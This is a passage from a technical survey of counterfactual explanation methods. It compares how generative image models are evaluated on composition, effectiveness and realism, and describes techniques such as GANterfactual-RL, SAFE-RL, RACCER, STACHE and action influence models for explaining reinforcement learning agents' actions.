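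The benchmark compared an ordinary VAE, a hierarchical VAE and a GAN, all with normalizing flows for the attributes. The images were the digits with varying stroke thickness and brightness, CelebA portraits at 64 by 64 pixels, and slices of brain scans from ADNI. The portraits had two graphs, one with smiling and eyeglasses as unrelated attributes and a fuller one with age, sex, beard and baldness. The brain graph had six attributes, three of which directly affect the image: brain volume, ventricle volume and slice position. The benchmark left out reversibility because not every intervention in it can be undone. The table gives some of the results, with composition measured after one and ten null interventions.

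| Measure | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, portraits with two attributes (LPIPS) | 0.295, 0.424 | 0.063, 0.200 | 0.290, 0.462 |
| Composition, brain scans (LPIPS) | 0.306, 0.384 | 0.101, 0.156 | 0.268, 0.323 |
| Effectiveness, requested digit (accuracy) | 0.775 | 0.972 | 0.451 |
| Effectiveness, requested ventricle volume (error) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Realism, portraits with four attributes (FID) | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
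| Realism, brain scans (FID) | 278.2 | 74.7 | 113.7 |
| Minimality, brain scans (CLD) | 0.352 | 0.347 | 0.353 |

The hierarchical VAE scored best on most measures and datasets. The GAN made the most realistic portraits under the fuller graph, but it altered faces and backgrounds, so many of them no longer looked like the original person. The minimality scores for brain scans are so close that they barely help rank the models.

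The choice of distance measure can reverse a ranking of models. Monteiro and colleagues prefer plain pixel differences, which don't depend on a trained network. On the portraits with two attributes, the GAN ranked first for composition by pixel difference (115) and the hierarchical VAE ranked last (129), although it visibly preserved the faces best. The LPIPS results matched what Melistas and colleagues saw, so they relied on LPIPS for photographs.

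The hierarchical VAE performed best, but fine-tuning it to make its images match the specified attributes produced unrealistic artefacts at 256 by 256 pixels. Melistas and colleagues also adapted a diffusion model, without much success. Its composition score on portraits was good after one null intervention (0.081), but after ten it rose to 0.542, worse than that of any model in the table.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

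Large pretrained generators now outperform the 2024 models at making the requested change. Vishnubhatla and colleagues used the four-attribute portraits and requested the opposite value of each attribute in turn. The table compares the hierarchical VAE with whichever pretrained-generator method had the highest F1. Causal-Adapter adds a small trained network to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The other two methods use Stable Diffusion 3 unaltered. One runs it backwards, and the other, FlowEdit, changes the photograph directly.

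| Attribute changed | Hierarchical VAE: F1, LPIPS from original | Best pretrained method: F1, LPIPS from original |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.246, 0.026 | 0.866, 0.078 (FlowEdit) |
| Sex | 0.742, 0.076 | 0.997, 0.246 (Causal-Adapter) |
| Beard | 0.476, 0.138 | 0.522, 0.351 (running backwards) |
| Baldness | 0.122, 0.229 | 0.497, 0.240 (Causal-Adapter) |

No method scores best on every attribute. FlowEdit, the best for age, scored only 0.039 for baldness. These scores are not comparable with those from 2024, when Melistas and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.611 for baldness with a hierarchical VAE. That is five times the score in the newer test, so the choice of interventions, training and classifier evidently strongly affects the scores.

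The hierarchical VAE has the best identity preservation score for age in the table, an LPIPS of 0.026, mostly because the faces did not age. To catch such cases, Vishnubhatla and colleagues calculate two reference scores. Returning the input gives an F1 of 0.142 for age, and generating a new face with the requested attributes gives 0.569. They treat an intervention as having failed if its F1 is in the lowest quarter of that range, which for age is below about 0.249. The hierarchical VAE's F1 is just below this threshold, so they leave its LPIPS out of the ranking.

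In Vishnubhatla and colleagues' brain scan experiments, a round trip revealed a much larger error in the method that runs the generator backwards than reproducing a scan without any intervention did. Reproducing the scan gave an LPIPS of 0.051, while enlarging the ventricles and then restoring their original volume gave 0.435. The direct method scored 0.022 and 0.047 on the same two tests. Vishnubhatla and colleagues discuss the second test under composition, but it measures reversibility because it changes the scan and then changes it back. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) runs one and three such round trips on whole brain volumes to reveal errors that accumulate. It also trains models on ADNI and measures their effectiveness on scans from a second study to test whether they work outside their own dataset.

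*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) adapts pretrained generators to smaller collections of medical images. One test changed the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the body. A classifier recognised the requested view in 99.6 per cent of the adapted model's images and 97.6 per cent of the hierarchical VAE's. The patient's sex, which should have stayed the same, matched the original in 94.8 per cent of the adapted model's images but only 73.4 per cent of the hierarchical VAE's. The adapted model works on compressed images and can't recover detail lost in compression, so Xing and colleagues accept somewhat worse composition and reversibility in return.

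### What a classifier cannot confirm

The reliability of an effectiveness score depends on the classifier used to measure it. Monteiro and colleagues trained a VAE on a set of digits in which each digit nearly always had its own colour. A classifier trained on digits with random colours recognised the requested digit in 97 per cent of the VAE's counterfactuals. A classifier trained on the biased digits recognised it in only 54 per cent, presumably because it relied partly on colour. Here the bias lowered the score, but it could also raise it. If most patients with a disease had their scans on one machine, a classifier might learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease, and a generative model that reproduced the machine's contrast without the disease would score well.

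One remedy is to resample the classifier's training data so that the attributes are independent, drawing a digit and a colour separately and then picking an image that has both. This works only if every combination occurs at least occasionally in the data. When 1 per cent of the digits had random colours, resampling raised the classifier's accuracy on unbiased digits from 90.7 to 96.7 per cent. Biased classifiers changed the ranking of the models only slightly, so they are more trustworthy for comparing models than for measuring how good any one of them is.

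Even an unbiased classifier makes mistakes. Melistas and colleagues trained two baldness classifiers, and the better one had an F1 of only 0.72 on real portraits, so a generative model's score of 0.61 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. They used different classifiers for fine-tuning and testing so that a model wouldn't score well merely by exploiting flaws in the classifier used to fine-tune it.

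Measuring effectiveness also assumes that the causal graph is correct. The new attributes pa′ include every effect that the graph predicts, and a model scores higher for producing them. If the graph had a false arrow from age to sex, like the one DEAR learned from CelebA, a model could get a perfect score by changing the person's sex along with their age. Vishnubhatla and colleagues also prove that any two methods that produce the requested attributes exactly have the same effectiveness, however much their images differ otherwise.

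### Stronger guidance and unrequested changes

Rasal and colleagues found that raising the guidance strength ω of a diffusion model makes the requested change more reliable, but it can also alter other attributes. The model receives all the attributes together, and ω strengthens them all, including those that should stay the same. Editing an image of a young woman to make her smile can therefore also make her look younger and more feminine. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) calls this attribute amplification.

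Their solution splits the attributes into two groups. One contains the changed attribute and its effects in the causal graph, and the other contains everything else. At each step, the model makes three noise estimates, one without any attributes, e(∅), and one for each group with the other group blanked out. The guided estimate is

e(∅) + ωₐ·[e(cₐ) − e(∅)] + ωᵢ·[e(cᵢ) − e(∅)],

where ωₐ applies to the affected group and ωᵢ to the group that should not change. The method needs no retraining, but it takes three runs of the network per step where ordinary guidance takes two. It also assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image, and the user has to choose both weights by trial.

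The next table shows the results when Xia and colleagues changed whether people in portraits were smiling. The first three columns of scores measure how well a classifier distinguishes the two values of each attribute, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column gives the average pixel error after a round trip.

| Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young | Round-trip error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
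| ω = 1 (no extra guidance) | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| ω = 3 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.263 |
| ωₐ = 3, ωᵢ = 1.2 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 0.177 |

Ordinary guidance improved the smiles but also made age and sex more pronounced. The classifier scored 90.3 for youth on the generated faces and 82.8 on real portraits, which suggests that the generated faces exaggerate the signs of age. Factored guidance improved the smiles just as much, with little change in the other attributes. Its round-trip error was also lower, but still well above the error without extra guidance. On chest X-rays, an intervention on sex raised the average score for the other attributes by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and 0.6 with factored guidance.

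The separation is less clean for age. With the same weights, changing a person's age lowered the score for sex from 95.7 to 90.0. Xia and colleagues count a lower score on unchanged attributes as better when they compare methods, but making a face's sex harder to recognise is also an unrequested change, so the size of the shift matters whether the score rises or falls.

They do not report composition. Both kinds of guidance use the same trained network, so their reconstructions without guidance are identical. With guidance, it is unclear which attributes belong in the affected group, because a null intervention changes none of them. Putting them all in the other group with ωᵢ = 1 would turn guidance off. This is a good reason not to compare the two methods by composition. Someone who has chosen one set of weights could still set "smiling" to the value it already has, keep it in the affected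 group, and measure how much the guidance alone changes the picture.

### Which measurements to report together

A useful report includes composition after one and after ten null interventions, reversibility for interventions that can sensibly be undone, realism, and minimality. It also includes effectiveness for every attribute, including those that should not change. For comparison, it lists the classifier's score on real images and the scores for copying the input and for generating a new image. The patterns below are more informative than any single number.

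| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Excellent composition and reversibility, effectiveness close to that of a copied input | The model ignores the request |
| Excellent effectiveness and realism, poor composition | The images are plausible but show a different case |
| Good composition after one null intervention, poor after ten | Each pass loses a little of the original |
| Good composition, poor reversibility | The model loses the case when it makes a change, or the change cannot be undone |
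| The requested attribute is right but others have shifted | Guidance is too strong, or the model has learned correlations as if they were effects |
| Effectiveness above the classifier's score on real images | The model exaggerates the attribute or exploits the classifier |

A counterfactual can be unidentifiable even when a model passes every test. The shift and mirror models of Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman fit the data equally well, but they turn an outcome of −0.2 into 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Both have perfect composition and reversibility, because they return exactly −0.2 after a null intervention or a round trip. They also have perfect effectiveness and realism, because both answers are positive, like every outcome under the new condition. Minimality doesn't consistently favour one model, because which model makes the smaller change depends on the outcome. The mirror model changes −0.2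 less, but the shift model changes −0.9 less, giving 0.1 where the mirror model gives 0.9.

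## Finding the smallest change to a situation that changes an agent's action

Suppose an agent's policy π picks action a in state s, and a user asks about another action, a′. The task is to find a state s′ that differs from s as little as possible and for which π(s′) = a′. This s′, called a counterfactual state, is a minimal-change counterfactual, like the loan advice of Wachter and colleagues.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pac-Man, where the player steers a character through a maze to eat pills and avoid ghosts. The agent does not take the shortest route to a pill in the corner. It may be avoiding a ghost near that route, or it may never have learned the route. When the ghost is removed and nothing else changes, the agent takes the shortest route, so the ghost was the reason.

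Three measurements recur in this work. *Validity* is the share of generated states in which the agent does take the requested action. *Proximity* and *sparsity* measure how little has changed. For an image made of S colour values between 0 and 255, Huber and colleagues define them as

proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255·S) and sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / S,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the changes and ‖·‖₀ counts the values that changed. An unaltered image scores 1 on both. Some of the other papers turn these scales round, so that lower is better.

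### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over unchanged

A policy, like a classifier, turns an input into one of a few outputs. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) therefore tried a method designed for classifiers on Atari video games, a common test for agents. The method either returned the original picture or covered it with snow-like specks.

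Generative methods for classifiers usually learn from the classifier's labelled training images, but an agent has no such dataset. A researcher can record the agent's states and actions as it plays, but this sample is unbalanced because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, the same situations recur across games, and some actions are rare.

The input is also harder to generate. A single frame of a ball game does not show which way the ball is moving, so Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together. A counterfactual state therefore consists of four images that must be consistent with one another.

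The last difficulty is that the reason for an action may not be in the observed state. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a self-driving taxi that takes a detour with a passenger on board to collect someone else. The useful counterfactual changes the taxi's goal and leaves the street as it is. Gajcin and Dusparic also list preferences between objectives, unexpected events and social expectations as causes of behaviour, and point out that a passenger is more likely to ask about the route than about one small turn of the steering wheel. The methods below all explain a single action through features of the state, so they best suit agents with one fixed goal.

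### Redrawing a frame for a different action

Olson and colleagues separate a frame's content from the agent's action, then combine the same content with a different action. They first split the trained agent's network in two. The early layers, A, turn the state s into a vector z = A(s) of 256 numbers, and the last layer turns z into a probability for each action, π(z). They keep the agent frozen and train several other networks alongside it.

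- The *encoder* E compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, E(s).
- The *discriminator* D tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from E(s). Training changes the encoder so that D's predictions become as undecided as possible, which strips E(s) of information about the action. A constant λ sets the weight of this aim.
- The *generator* G redraws the frame from E(s) and the action probabilities together, and its loss is the squared difference from the real frame.
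- The *Wasserstein autoencoder* compresses z into a code z_w of 128 numbers and expands it again. Its loss also makes the codes follow a simple distribution with few gaps, so that a code between those of two real states is likely to stand for a plausible state as well.

Without the discriminator, the generator can rebuild the frame from E(s) alone. It then doesn't use the action probabilities, so changing them doesn't change the frame it generates.

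To request action a′, one could give the generator a probability of 1 for a′ and 0 for everything else. But agents seldom produce such extreme probabilities, and the generator draws poor frames from inputs unlike those in its training. The program instead searches for a new code by minimising

‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′)),

where E_w and D_w are the two halves of the Wasserstein autoencoder. The left-hand term keeps the code close to that of the original state, and the right-hand term falls as a′ becomes more probable. For example, raising the probability of a′ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the right-hand term by 2.2, so the search will accept a squared distance of up to 2.2 to achieve it. The agent's last layer turns the result into action probabilities, and the generator combines these with the original E(s) to draw the counterfactual frame.

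Removing parts of this system showed why they are needed. A generator that drew frames from z alone reproduced real frames accurately, but its counterfactuals were quite unrealistic. A generator that received E(s) and z_w, without the action probabilities, usually left the frame unchanged. Training also ignores any pixel that is already within two brightness levels of its target, because small objects, such as a shot in Space Invaders, cover so few pixels that the error on the background would otherwise outweigh the error on them.

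In Seaquest, a submarine game, one counterfactual added an enemy on the left, and the agent turned round and fired instead. Olson and colleagues also planted a defect by training a Space Invaders agent with its own ship hidden from it. The method exposed this defect, because the counterfactuals for this agent never moved the ship. For comparison, they searched 25 million recorded frames for the one whose z was closest to the original's among those where the agent took a different action. The frames found this way were real, but many were very unlike the original, with aliens added or the whole game reset. In some, the ship had also moved, which hid the defect.

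The search changes a vector inside the agent to make a′ more likely. The last step is the weak point, because nothing in training requires the finished frame to have the same effect when the agent receives it as input.

### Treating each action as a kind of picture

GANterfactual-RL addresses this with image translation, which can, for example, turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra with the same background. Each action defines a domain, the set of states in which the agent takes that action. To explain why the agent went left instead of right, the method translates a "left" frame into a "right" frame. Huber and colleagues use StarGAN, a network that translates between any number of domains, and train it with three losses.

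The adversarial loss is the usual GAN contest between a generator G and a discriminator. For the classification loss, the discriminator also learns to predict the agent's action from a real frame, and the generator learns to produce frames for which it predicts a′. The reconstruction loss,

E[ ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁ ],

penalises any difference that remains after translating a frame to a′ and back to a. It has ten times the weight of the classification loss and discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action. Training requires only pairs of states and actions, so the method works without access to the agent's network.

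The quality of the counterfactuals depends heavily on how the training data is recorded. During recording, the agent takes a random action a fifth of the time, which leads it into more varied situations. Huber and colleagues discard the state-action pairs with random actions because these do not reflect the agent's policy. They then delete duplicates and remove examples of common actions until all actions are equally frequent. For one Pac-Man agent, this reduced 400,000 recorded states to about 41,000. They also switch off a standard step of StarGAN's training that mirrors some images, which is suitable for faces, because the agent might act differently in a mirrored maze.

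They tested three Pac-Man agents, which they had trained on different rewards, and the two Space Invaders agents of Olson and colleagues.

| Agent | Validity: GANterfactual-RL | Validity: earlier method | Sparsity: GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity: earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual reward | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Pac-Man, reward for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
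| Pac-Man, reward for avoiding ghosts | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, ship hidden | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so an agent acting at random would produce the requested action in 0.20 or 0.17 of cases. The earlier method scores close to that in four of the five rows. GANterfactual-RL does much better, but between 30 and 54 per cent of its frames fail to produce the action they are supposed to explain. One likely reason is that the generator trains against the discriminator's imitation of the agent rather than the agent itself. Skipping the data cleaning also made results worse, lowering validity for the first Pac-Man agent from 0.59 to 0.45 and sparsity from 0.73 to 0.50.

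Proximity was always above 0.99 for both methods, because most of a game screen is background that neither changes much. For the first Pac-Man agent, a proximity of 0.997 and a sparsity of 0.73 mean that 27 per cent of the colour values changed, by an average of about 3 levels out of 255. A ghost that appears or vanishes changes its pixels by far more, so most of the other changes must be too faint to see.

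The measured validity may also include action changes that the generator's edits didn't cause. The generator produces one frame, but the agent needs four, so Huber and colleagues stack four copies of the same frame. This removes all motion, so a ball flying towards the paddle looks the same as one flying away from it. The agent may change its action because the motion is missing, whatever the generator drew. A simple control is to stack four copies of the original frame and check that the agent still takes its original action.

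### Generating all four frames

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, add that repeating frames can mislead training, because the recorded action was the agent's response to four different frames. Their generator takes the four real frames and a saliency map m, which estimates how much each pixel influences the agent on a scale from 0 to 1, and produces four new frames. One part of the generator creates new content, and another determines for each pixel whether to use it or keep the original.

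Two of the losses are new. One of them,

E[ ‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁ ],

penalises changes to pixels that the map rates as unimportant. The other trains the generator to predict the saliency map of the altered frames. The classification loss now uses the agent itself, −log π(a′ | s′), in place of an imitation. In return, the method needs the agent's internal weights, which GANterfactual-RL does not.

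Samadi and colleagues tested three agents in each of five environments, two of them driving simulations. The table gives the lowest and highest validity among the three agents, in per cent.

| Environment | SAFE-RL | GANterfactual-RL | Method of Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 99–100 | 74–78 | 81–100 |
| Roundabout | 60–100 | 28–82 | training failed |
| Pong | 94–100 | 66–85 | 71–96 |
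| Space Invaders | 46–57 | 30–35 | 71–100 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 39–43 | 25–41 | 76–100 |

The figures in the right-hand column are very different from the 17 to 28 per cent that Huber and colleagues measured for the same method. The last two rows result from the retrained version drawing the same scenes over and over. Like the VAE without an encoder in the tests by Monteiro and colleagues, it met the request but ignored the original, which is visible in the proximity scores. In Ms Pac-Man, this method changed pixels by an average of 16 to 18 levels, and SAFE-RL by less than 2. SAFE-RL fails in more than half of cases in that game, but its frames still show the situation being explained.

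In the highway environment, SAFE-RL's changes are easy to interpret. To change one agent's action from "idle" to "right", SAFE-RL placed a car directly ahead of it, whereas GANterfactual-RL moved another car off the road. Without either of the two new losses, validity for one highway agent was 77 per cent. Adding only the saliency prediction raised it to 95 per cent, and adding both raised it to 100 per cent.

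This success depends on the saliency map. If the map misses an object that matters, the generator is penalised for changing it. Olson and colleagues cite findings that some saliency methods produce the same map even after the network's parameters are randomised, so a map is not always a reliable guide to what the network uses.

### Near in features, far away in play

Many agents receive a list of features, such as positions and counts, instead of an image. The distance between two states is then easy to measure by comparing their features, but Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this is the wrong distance for an agent. Two states that differ in only one feature may be many moves apart, or the agent may be unable to get from one to the other. The rules of the environment can fix a feature, such as the position of the goal, even if nobody has marked it as unchangeable.

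In a small example, an agent stands in column 2 of the middle row of a five-by-five grid, and a dragon stands in column 5 of the same row. A wall that nobody can remove fills the square in column 3, between them, and the dragon never moves. The agent shoots whenever it shares a row or column with the dragon and nothing is in the way. The agent now moves up, and the user asks why it does not shoot. The size of a change is one unit for each square that something moves and one unit for adding or removing a wall.

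- With the wall gone, the agent would shoot. This state is 1 unit away, and no sequence of moves leads to it.
- With the agent in column 4 of the middle row, past the wall, it would also shoot. This state is 2 units away but takes four moves: up, right, right, down.
- With the agent in column 5, one row above the dragon, it would shoot as well. This state is 4 units away and also takes four moves.

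*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a suitable state and scores the sequence with three losses.

*Reachability* is the number of actions in A, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the maximum is 20 actions, both reachable states above have a reachability of 4/20 = 0.2.

*Fidelity*, where lower is better, is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take these actions itself, which the program estimates from the agent's Q-values. Suppose the agent takes each of the first three moves with probability 0.9, and then goes down with probability 0.6 or right with probability 0.3. Fidelity is then 1 − 0.9³·0.6 = 0.56 for the state in column 4 and 1 − 0.9³·0.3 = 0.78 for the one in column 5.

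*Stochastic certainty* allows for chance. The program carries out A several times and records how often the agent then chooses a′. If a tree sometimes grows across the path and the agent shoots in eight of ten runs, the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

With equal weights, the loss is 0.96 for the state in column 4 and 1.18 for the one in column 5, so RACCER would show the user the first.

To find such sequences, the program builds a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are actions. It repeatedly walks down the tree, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, and expands the state it reaches. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent does not choose a′ and returns the best-scoring state that remains. The program must be able to restart the environment from any chosen state.

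In a 5-by-5 dragon game and in Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery squares, all of RACCER's states were valid and possible because it only visits states that the game can produce and discards the invalid ones. It found a counterfactual for 75 per cent of requests in the dragon game and 81 per cent in Frozen Lake. GANterfactual-RL gave a valid counterfactual for 58 and 46 per cent respectively, and 24 per cent of its dragon states broke the game's rules. Most of the requests that RACCER could not answer were for an action that a well-trained agent would never take, such as going left when the target is in the rightmost column. For a half-trained agent in Frozen Lake, RACCER answered only 44 per cent of requests.

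Requiring the state to be reachable also changes which question the explanation answers. The state without the wall explains why the agent is not shooting now, while the state in column 4 shows when it will shoot. The wall is still there in column 4, so the user has to work out that it was the obstacle. The reachable state is the better answer for someone who wants to bring about a different action, but the impossible one may well be more informative for someone inspecting the policy.

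### Searching every nearby state

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) aims to inspect the policy and allows states that the agent could never reach. Its distance adds up the differences in numerical features and counts 1 for each categorical feature, such as colour, that changed. Starting from s, the program queries the agent in every state one unit away, then moves outwards from those where the action stayed the same. It never needs to search beyond a state where the action changed, because the agent still takes the original action in every state nearer than the nearest counterfactual.

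The search returns the *robustness region*, which is the connected set of states around s in which the agent keeps its action. It also returns the minimal counterfactuals, which are all the states closest to s, under the chosen distance, in which the action changes. Because the program queries the real policy every time, every counterfactual it returns is valid (100 per cent validity).

Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a taxi game at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick them up. The untrained agent drove into a wall, and its region of nine states had no clear pattern. The fully trained agent picked the passenger up, and its region contained three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi by one square or putting the passenger elsewhere changed the action, as it should. In another state, the taxi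 has to drive south to reach the passenger. Halfway through training, the agent still drove the wrong way, and its region contained one state. By the end of training, the region contained 125. Whether a large region is a good or bad sign therefore depends on how many situations the action is right in.

The answers are exact only for the features and distance that the user chose. If the user described the taxi's position as a named location instead of two coordinates, every other square would be equally near. The number of states grows quickly with the number of features, so for large problems the program has to stop at the first distance where it finds a counterfactual, without mapping the whole region.

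### A comparison outside games

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. The agent sees 38 features and decides how many bikes to move from one station to another. The methods are a version of GANterfactual-RL for feature lists, RACCER's tree search, and two RACCER variants that replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for past actions that would have led to one.

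| Method | Time per explanation | States that obey the rules | Share of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 1 millisecond | 82% | 0.69 |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 100% | 0.31 |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 0.57 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 0.59 |

GANterfactual-RL needs more than half a day of training before it can produce a counterfactual, while the other methods need no training. The rules were simple. For example, no station could hold more bikes than it had room for. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of the 100 states, but this was easy because any different action counted. A state in which the agent moves seven bikes instead of six would have been enough, though it would explain little about why the agent moved bikes between those two stations.

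### Recognising a bad counterfactual state

Impossible states are often easy to spot in pictures. Olson and colleagues' generator once drew two submarines in Seaquest, although there is only ever one. It had to combine a frame with action probabilities that belonged to a different submarine position, and it drew a submarine in both positions. When Samadi and colleagues ran the same method on Pong, it drew a second paddle and changed the score. An impossible state looks like any other when it is a list of 38 numbers, so someone has to write rules for which states are possible and check them with a program. An agent's action in an impossible state still shows what its policy does there, but the policy may be responding to inputs that training never covered.

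Objects can also disappear by accident. Shots in Space Invaders sometimes vanished because Olson and colleagues' generator drew them poorly, and a missing shot might change the agent's action. Researchers can check for this with the composition test for counterfactual images, by giving the generator the action the agent already takes and then feeding the resulting image to the agent. If the agent's action changes, the generator's errors alone are enough to change it, and the generator's counterfactuals for that state are unreliable.

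Some changes are too small to see. Olson and colleagues' generated frames barely differed from the originals when λ was low and became distorted when it was high. Even at a good setting, many requested actions left the frame unchanged. For their demonstrations, they therefore chose the action in each state that required the largest change in z_w. They also highlighted the differences in colour, which helps viewers find them but does not make them meaningful.

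Several counterfactuals may be equally near. In the taxi's pickup state, moving either the taxi or the passenger is a change of one unit. A generator that returns one picture might show only the passenger's move, so the user would not learn that the taxi's position also matters. STACHE avoids this problem by listing all the nearest states. With a generator, the user can at least request a counterfactual for each of the other actions and see whether the same objects keep changing.

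Adversarial changes, the scattered pixel changes that also undermine counterfactuals for image classifiers, are the hardest to detect. Suppose an agent sees four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and the difference between its scores for two actions is a weighted sum of these 28,224 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that favors the other action, shifts the difference by 28,224 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 1.1, which may well be enough to change the action. If it does, the result is valid and has a proximity of 0.996, about the same as GANterfactual-RL's frames. Only its sparsity, which is 0, shows the problem, and a more selective attack could improve that too. Because adversarial changes can raise the agent's probability of a′, Olson and colleagues decided against using it as a measure of quality.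 A practical check is to keep the change that a person can see, such as the missing ghost, restore every other pixel, and query the agent again. If the agent goes back to its original action, removing the ghost was not enough to explain the change in action.

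## Explaining an action by the chain of effects it starts

A counterfactual state shows which features of a situation an action depends on, but not what the action is for. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player builds a base, trains an army and attacks an opponent. An agent earns no reward for building a supply depot until the extra soldiers it can then support destroy something. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains such actions by tracing a path from the action to the reward through a causal model of the game.

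### Arrows labelled with actions

An action influence model is a structural causal model (SCM) over the features of the state, in which each arrow is labelled with an action. For a simplified StarCraft II, the model has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers and attack. Its nine variables include the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and soldiers, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The last two are the reward variables, where every path ends. Depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only when the agent trains soldiers, so the arrows from depots and barracks to soldiers are both labelled "train".

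A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. A person draws the graph, and the program fits the equations by regression to the agent's stored experience, in which each record contains a state, action, reward and next state. Each record updates only the equations for the action the agent took. For example, a record in which the agent built a depot updates the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

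The method sets every variable to its observed value and skips abduction, so for an untaken action it gives an average prediction, not a structural counterfactual.

### "Why?" and "why not?"

To answer "why did you build a depot?", the program starts at the variable the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the reward variables:

depots → soldiers → destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

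This whole path is the complete explanation. Long paths would overwhelm a reader, so the minimally complete explanation keeps only the first variable, the reward variables and the variables immediately before the rewards. Here the two explanations are the same, but if there were two more variables between depots and soldiers, the minimally complete explanation would omit both.

The search follows the arrows regardless of what the agent does next. Depots lead to soldiers only if the agent trains some, and soldiers destroy buildings only if the agent attacks. The explanation would be the same for an agent that built depots but never attacked.

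To answer a "why not?" question, the program compares two paths. In the example from Madumal and colleagues, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. It builds a depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program creates a second version of the state, meant to represent the conditions under which barracks would be the right choice. The only difference is that this version has 3 depots. The program keeps that difference and adds the reward variables. A template then produces a sentence saying that a depot is more desirable because it gives more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence doesn't include the numbers 1 and 3.

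The source of the 3 is unclear. Under the formal definition, the program should keep the causes of the untaken action at their current values and compute that action's effects. For building barracks, this would change the numbers of barracks, soldiers and destroyed enemies, but in the example these stay the same and the number of depots changes. Madumal and colleagues describe the 3 as the optimal value of the depot variable, so it is best read as the model's estimate of how many depots are enough. Feeding the three-depot state to the policy would show whether the agent would build barracks in that state, but the method doesn't include this check.

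The equations also have the least data for the situations that "why not?" questions are about. The equation for building barracks is fitted only to moments when the agent built barracks, but "Why not build barracks?" is always about a moment when it did not. Random actions early in training help, because the agent then tries building barracks in more kinds of state.

### Predicting the next action

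Besides running a study with 120 people, Madumal and colleagues tested computationally whether the model can predict the agent's next action. For each equation, the program predicts the variable's next value and takes the absolute difference from its current value. It then predicts the action whose equation gives the largest difference, on the assumption that a good agent will choose the action with the biggest impact.

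The table gives the percentage of actions predicted correctly in six environments. The last column comes from a follow-up by the same researchers, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent's choices.

| Environment | Actions | Influence model, linear equations | Influence model, neural network equations | Decision tree imitating the agent |
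|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 88.7 |
| Taxi | 6 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 68.4 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 4, continuous | 56.9 | 56.7 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7 | 91.4 | 97.4 |

The model does worst on BipedalWalker because it has one equation per action, which requires a fixed list of actions, and BipedalWalker's actions are continuous. Madumal and colleagues attribute the StarCraft II result to the game's clear causal structure.

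The test is weak evidence that the explanations are true of the agent, because the equations describe how actions affect the game and do not include the policy network. If two agents with different policies play the same game, and the equations fit the game perfectly, the rule predicts the same action for both agents in every state. Whenever the agents choose differently, it is wrong about at least one of them. Both agents' explanations for building a depot would also be the same. *Distal Explanations* acknowledges that explanations of this kind show what makes an action worth taking, not what led the agent to take it.

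The rule also depends on units. If attacking would lower the soldiers' health by 20 points and building would add one depot, the rule predicts an attack. If health is divided by 100, the first change becomes 0.2 and the rule predicts a depot. The rule also ignores the sign of a change, so a harmful change counts as much as a useful one of the same size. A low score could therefore mean that the equations are wrong, or just that the agent doesn't choose the action with the largest effect. A high score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent takes its most common action, since always guessing that action may do nearly as well.

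### What an action makes possible later

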